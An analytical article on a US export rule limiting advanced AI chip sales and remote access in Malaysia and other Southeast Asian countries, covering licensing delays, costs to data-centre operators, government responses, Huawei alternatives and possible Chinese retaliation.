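Nvidia can sell undelivered chips to another buyer, so the rule should cost it little while demand exceeds supply. But an operator in Johor has already paid for a building, a power connection and perhaps the chips. If 10,000 H100s stand idle for six months, the operator loses about $88 million in rent at $2 per chip per hour. If it immediately finds a new tenant at $1.50 instead, it loses about $44 million a year. Operators with loans to repay will probably cut their prices, which would benefit start-ups and universities that couldn't afford the chips before.

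### Contracts signed before the rule

Tan reports that Chinese companies have already reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts lasting five to seven years. If a developer agreed to rent 10,000 H100s for five years at $2 per chip per hour, the contract would be worth about $876 million. After the first year, the operator would still expect to receive about $700 million.

If BIS refuses a licence, the contract determines who bears the loss. Some contracts oblige customers to pay for capacity whether or not they use it, while others release both sides if the service becomes illegal. Even a contract that favours the operator may be hard to enforce against a company in China. The operator's lender therefore has to consider the terms of the rental contract as well as the demand for chips.

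Investors began to worry before BIS released the rule. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost about an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Investors were trying to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed, so the scandal probably explains most of that fall. The rule is a more likely cause of the next fall, when shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders dropped by nearly 20 per cent the day after BIS announced it, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which cites The Edge Malaysia.

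### Two buyers in Malaysia

The separate licence for Malaysia and four other countries can harm companies with no Chinese customers. For example, a Malaysian operator and an American hyperscaler might each want to install 10,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur to serve local banks and hospitals.

| | Malaysian operator | American hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The supplier applies to BIS for a licence | The supplier can ship at once |
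| What BIS considers | US security and foreign policy, Malaysia's export controls, and Malaysia's cooperation with BIS | No advance decision |
| After delivery | The operator meets any licence conditions | The supplier files monthly reports |
| Rent lost in a six-month wait | About $88 million | None |

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the factors that BIS will consider. An operator in Malaysia controls neither the country's export laws nor how well its officials work with Washington, so BIS could refuse a careful company because of the Malaysian government.

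Six months is only an assumption, since BIS has not had time to establish a record. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies from Singapore, expects "delays of months" for new projects, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. An analyst cited by NextShark says an earlier US chip rule delayed the award of Malaysian projects by six to seven months. Banks may also refuse to lend until the operator knows when its chips will arrive, which would add the wait for a loan to the wait for a licence.

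A Malaysian bank that needs computing power in January will probably sign with the hyperscaler. If it signs for five years, the local operator cannot compete for that business until 2032, even if BIS approves the operator's chips in the summer. A short licensing delay could affect who serves the Malaysian market for years.

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports that may hit* describes the likely result as a "two-tier operating environment" that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19 could raise* (2026), American cloud companies are also likely to gain an advantage in Thailand.

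Local companies can still earn money by leasing data centers to American ones. The exemption depends on where the company that receives or uses the chips is headquartered, so a Malaysian builder could lease a hall to Microsoft, which would bring its own chips and deal with the customers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, expects American officials to need less information about buyers whose ultimate customers are US companies or hyperscalers.

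Hendrichs thinks the rule will be particularly hard on telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Companies that rent from an American cloud will be less affected. The rule thus encourages Malaysians to depend on American providers, although the June order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a reason not to.

BIS has a security argument for the exemption, because it can punish an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But American ownership did not keep Chinese tenants out before the rule, as Oracle's cluster for ByteDance shows. The separate limit on Chinese rentals, which applies to both buyers, should keep them out now. For a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers, the extra licence mainly addresses the risk of someone smuggling the chips out of the building. BIS could reduce that risk with inspections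 and tracking instead of delaying every purchase.

### What Southeast Asia could lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026 (RM123.5 billion of RM350.4 billion). Tan puts US hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, so American companies also have money at stake in the region's growth.

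Nobody knows exactly how much of this capacity serves Chinese customers. The Straits Times reports industry estimates of about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) gives a range of 32 to 63 per cent for Southeast Asia as a whole, but it counts all capacity with links to China, which may include sites the rule doesn't cover. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers when the rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these customers, and those that provide only space and power may not know who uses the machines.

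The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres lose six months of operations and a quarter of current construction is postponed. The loss is small for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

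CIMB's worst case may be too mild, because a licence refusal would not expire after six months. If BIS turned down most applications and operators found few new tenants, the loss could continue into 2028. The national loss would probably still be modest, since much of the spending on a data centre goes to imported chips. Local owners, builders and lenders would suffer far more than the average Malaysian.

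### How governments have responded

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "we will comply" in a television interview on 25 November and played down the likely damage. He argued that Western hyperscalers dominate the Malaysian market and that data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. The Straits Times reports that after the US blacklisted several companies in the region, Malaysia promised to tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

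Johari says the government will inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once Washington has explained them. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will cover only chips subject to US export controls. Malaysia began planning them before BIS issued the November rule, but they should now help its companies too, since BIS will consider the country's controls when it reviews their applications. The Malaysian government expects to present a separate data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times.

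Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, pointed out that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore. The government presumably hopes Washington will distinguish Singapore's legitimate businesses from companies like Megaspeed.

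In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Teo said Singapore began investigating Megaspeed by itself in February 2025 and got very little help from Supermicro, an American server maker that it believes was involved in the transactions. Singapore's authorities say their American counterparts also gave them little help. BIS now plans to consider Singapore's cooperation when it decides whether Singapore companies may buy chips. Teo acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, but the episode makes it harder to blame weak enforcement on Singapore alone.

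The researcher Ryan Fedasiuk thinks BIS chose the four Southeast Asian countries because smugglers and Chinese renters had used them heavily. He cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. He finds the choice of Brazil more puzzling, although he notes its weak rules on disclosing who runs a business, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

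Some costs fall outside those five countries. Holland & Knight report that the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement too, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new factory checks, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### Buying from China instead

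If American chips become too hard to get, a Malaysian operator might consider Huawei's, but Huawei currently has too few to replace American supply on a large scale. Matching the 700,000 H100-equivalents added in Johor and Batam this year would take about 1.4 million Ascend 950s, or nearly two years of production at Huawei's planned 2026 rate.

A single showcase project would be much easier to supply. An operator that wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need about 20,000 Ascend 950s, less than 3 per cent of a year's planned production. Beijing might decide that a foothold in Malaysia was worth making Chinese customers wait. Local engineers could learn to use Huawei's software through small deals like this, which could make a larger switch easier later.

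The risk will grow if Huawei solves its production problems. Tan reports that Southeast Asia's co-location market, in which operators rent out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers, should grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Companies that equip data centres opening in 2030 may have a real choice of chips, and a company that waited eight months for an American licence in 2027 will take that delay into account.

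But buying Chinese chips is politically risky for countries that also want American investment. BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with penalties that include a lower status in the US export-control system. Buying from Huawei does not itself evade a rule on American chips, but a Malaysian minister might reasonably doubt that Washington would treat the two separately. Western hyperscalers dominate Malaysia's cloud market, so the country could lose more from a quarrel with the United States than it would gain from a Huawei contract.

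China can export AI models far more easily than chips because foreign customers can run open-weight models on Nvidia hardware. Chinese cloud services are harder to export because Alibaba and its Chinese rivals need computing power in the region, and the November rule restricts how much they can rent there. American cloud providers may therefore face less competition from both Chinese and local companies.

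### Retaliation

On 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry made a similar threat the same day, NDTV Profit reports. Neither ministry said what China would do or when. Both left room to negotiate, and BIS can do the same by approving some rental licences.

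China's rare-earth controls of 2025 ended in a truce in which Washington suspended its newest export controls, so Beijing has good reason to think that restricting rare-earth exports works. Tan calls the truce a tactical pause and warns that China can use its position in rare earths again at any time.

Rare-earth controls would mostly hurt companies outside cloud computing. A manufacturer of electric motors or missiles can't protect itself by vetting the customers who rent chips in Johor, and it gains nothing when a cloud provider wins a Malaysian customer. An estimate that counts only the losses of Nvidia and the cloud providers would therefore omit what could be the rule's largest cost to American business.

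Retaliation would also hurt China, because each interruption in supply gives American and European manufacturers another reason to finance mines and magnet factories outside China. Beijing therefore has some reason to save the threat for a larger dispute.

House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking machines to the annual defence package, people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would further limit sales of chipmaking machines. ASML, a Dutch company, expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so it could bear much of the cost. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad or monitor where they are held. The package had not become law when Eastland wrote.

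### A narrow rule and a broad one

The AI Overwatch Act also includes limits on Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The House's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such access by any foreign person. This broader scope could affect American cloud companies more than anything in the November rule.

A narrow rule on large Chinese users puts at risk revenue from roughly 1 million of the 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent, and some of that revenue would have gone to non-American companies. If other foreign customers rent 3 million (an illustrative figure), a broad rule that drove away a third of that business would cost providers as much business as losing every Chinese customer. American companies would probably bear more of the loss from a broad rule, because they dominate cloud markets such as Europe's. The customers who left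 might also move their storage, databases and office software.

A broad power could do less damage than this if BIS used it sparingly, but the June order gave foreign customers reason to worry about how BIS might use it. European supporters of local clouds could cite such a law in every debate about public contracts.

Narrow rules also burden providers, who have to work out which customers are Chinese. Barring every foreigner would make that check simpler, but Tan warns that it would lead to lost revenue, angry companies and diplomatic disputes. As a compromise, he mentions restricting access only to chips that are already subject to export limits. A German company could then stream films and store files on American clouds without new checks, which would apply only to customers renting advanced AI chips.

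The November rule combines both approaches. Its worldwide limit on rentals is fairly narrow, but its licence requirement for the five countries is broad and delays companies that Washington has no reason to distrust. BIS could keep the security benefit and avoid much of the delay by approving reliable buyers in advance, as it already does for some transactions with the United Arab Emirates. An approved Malaysian hospital could then order chips almost as easily as Microsoft does.
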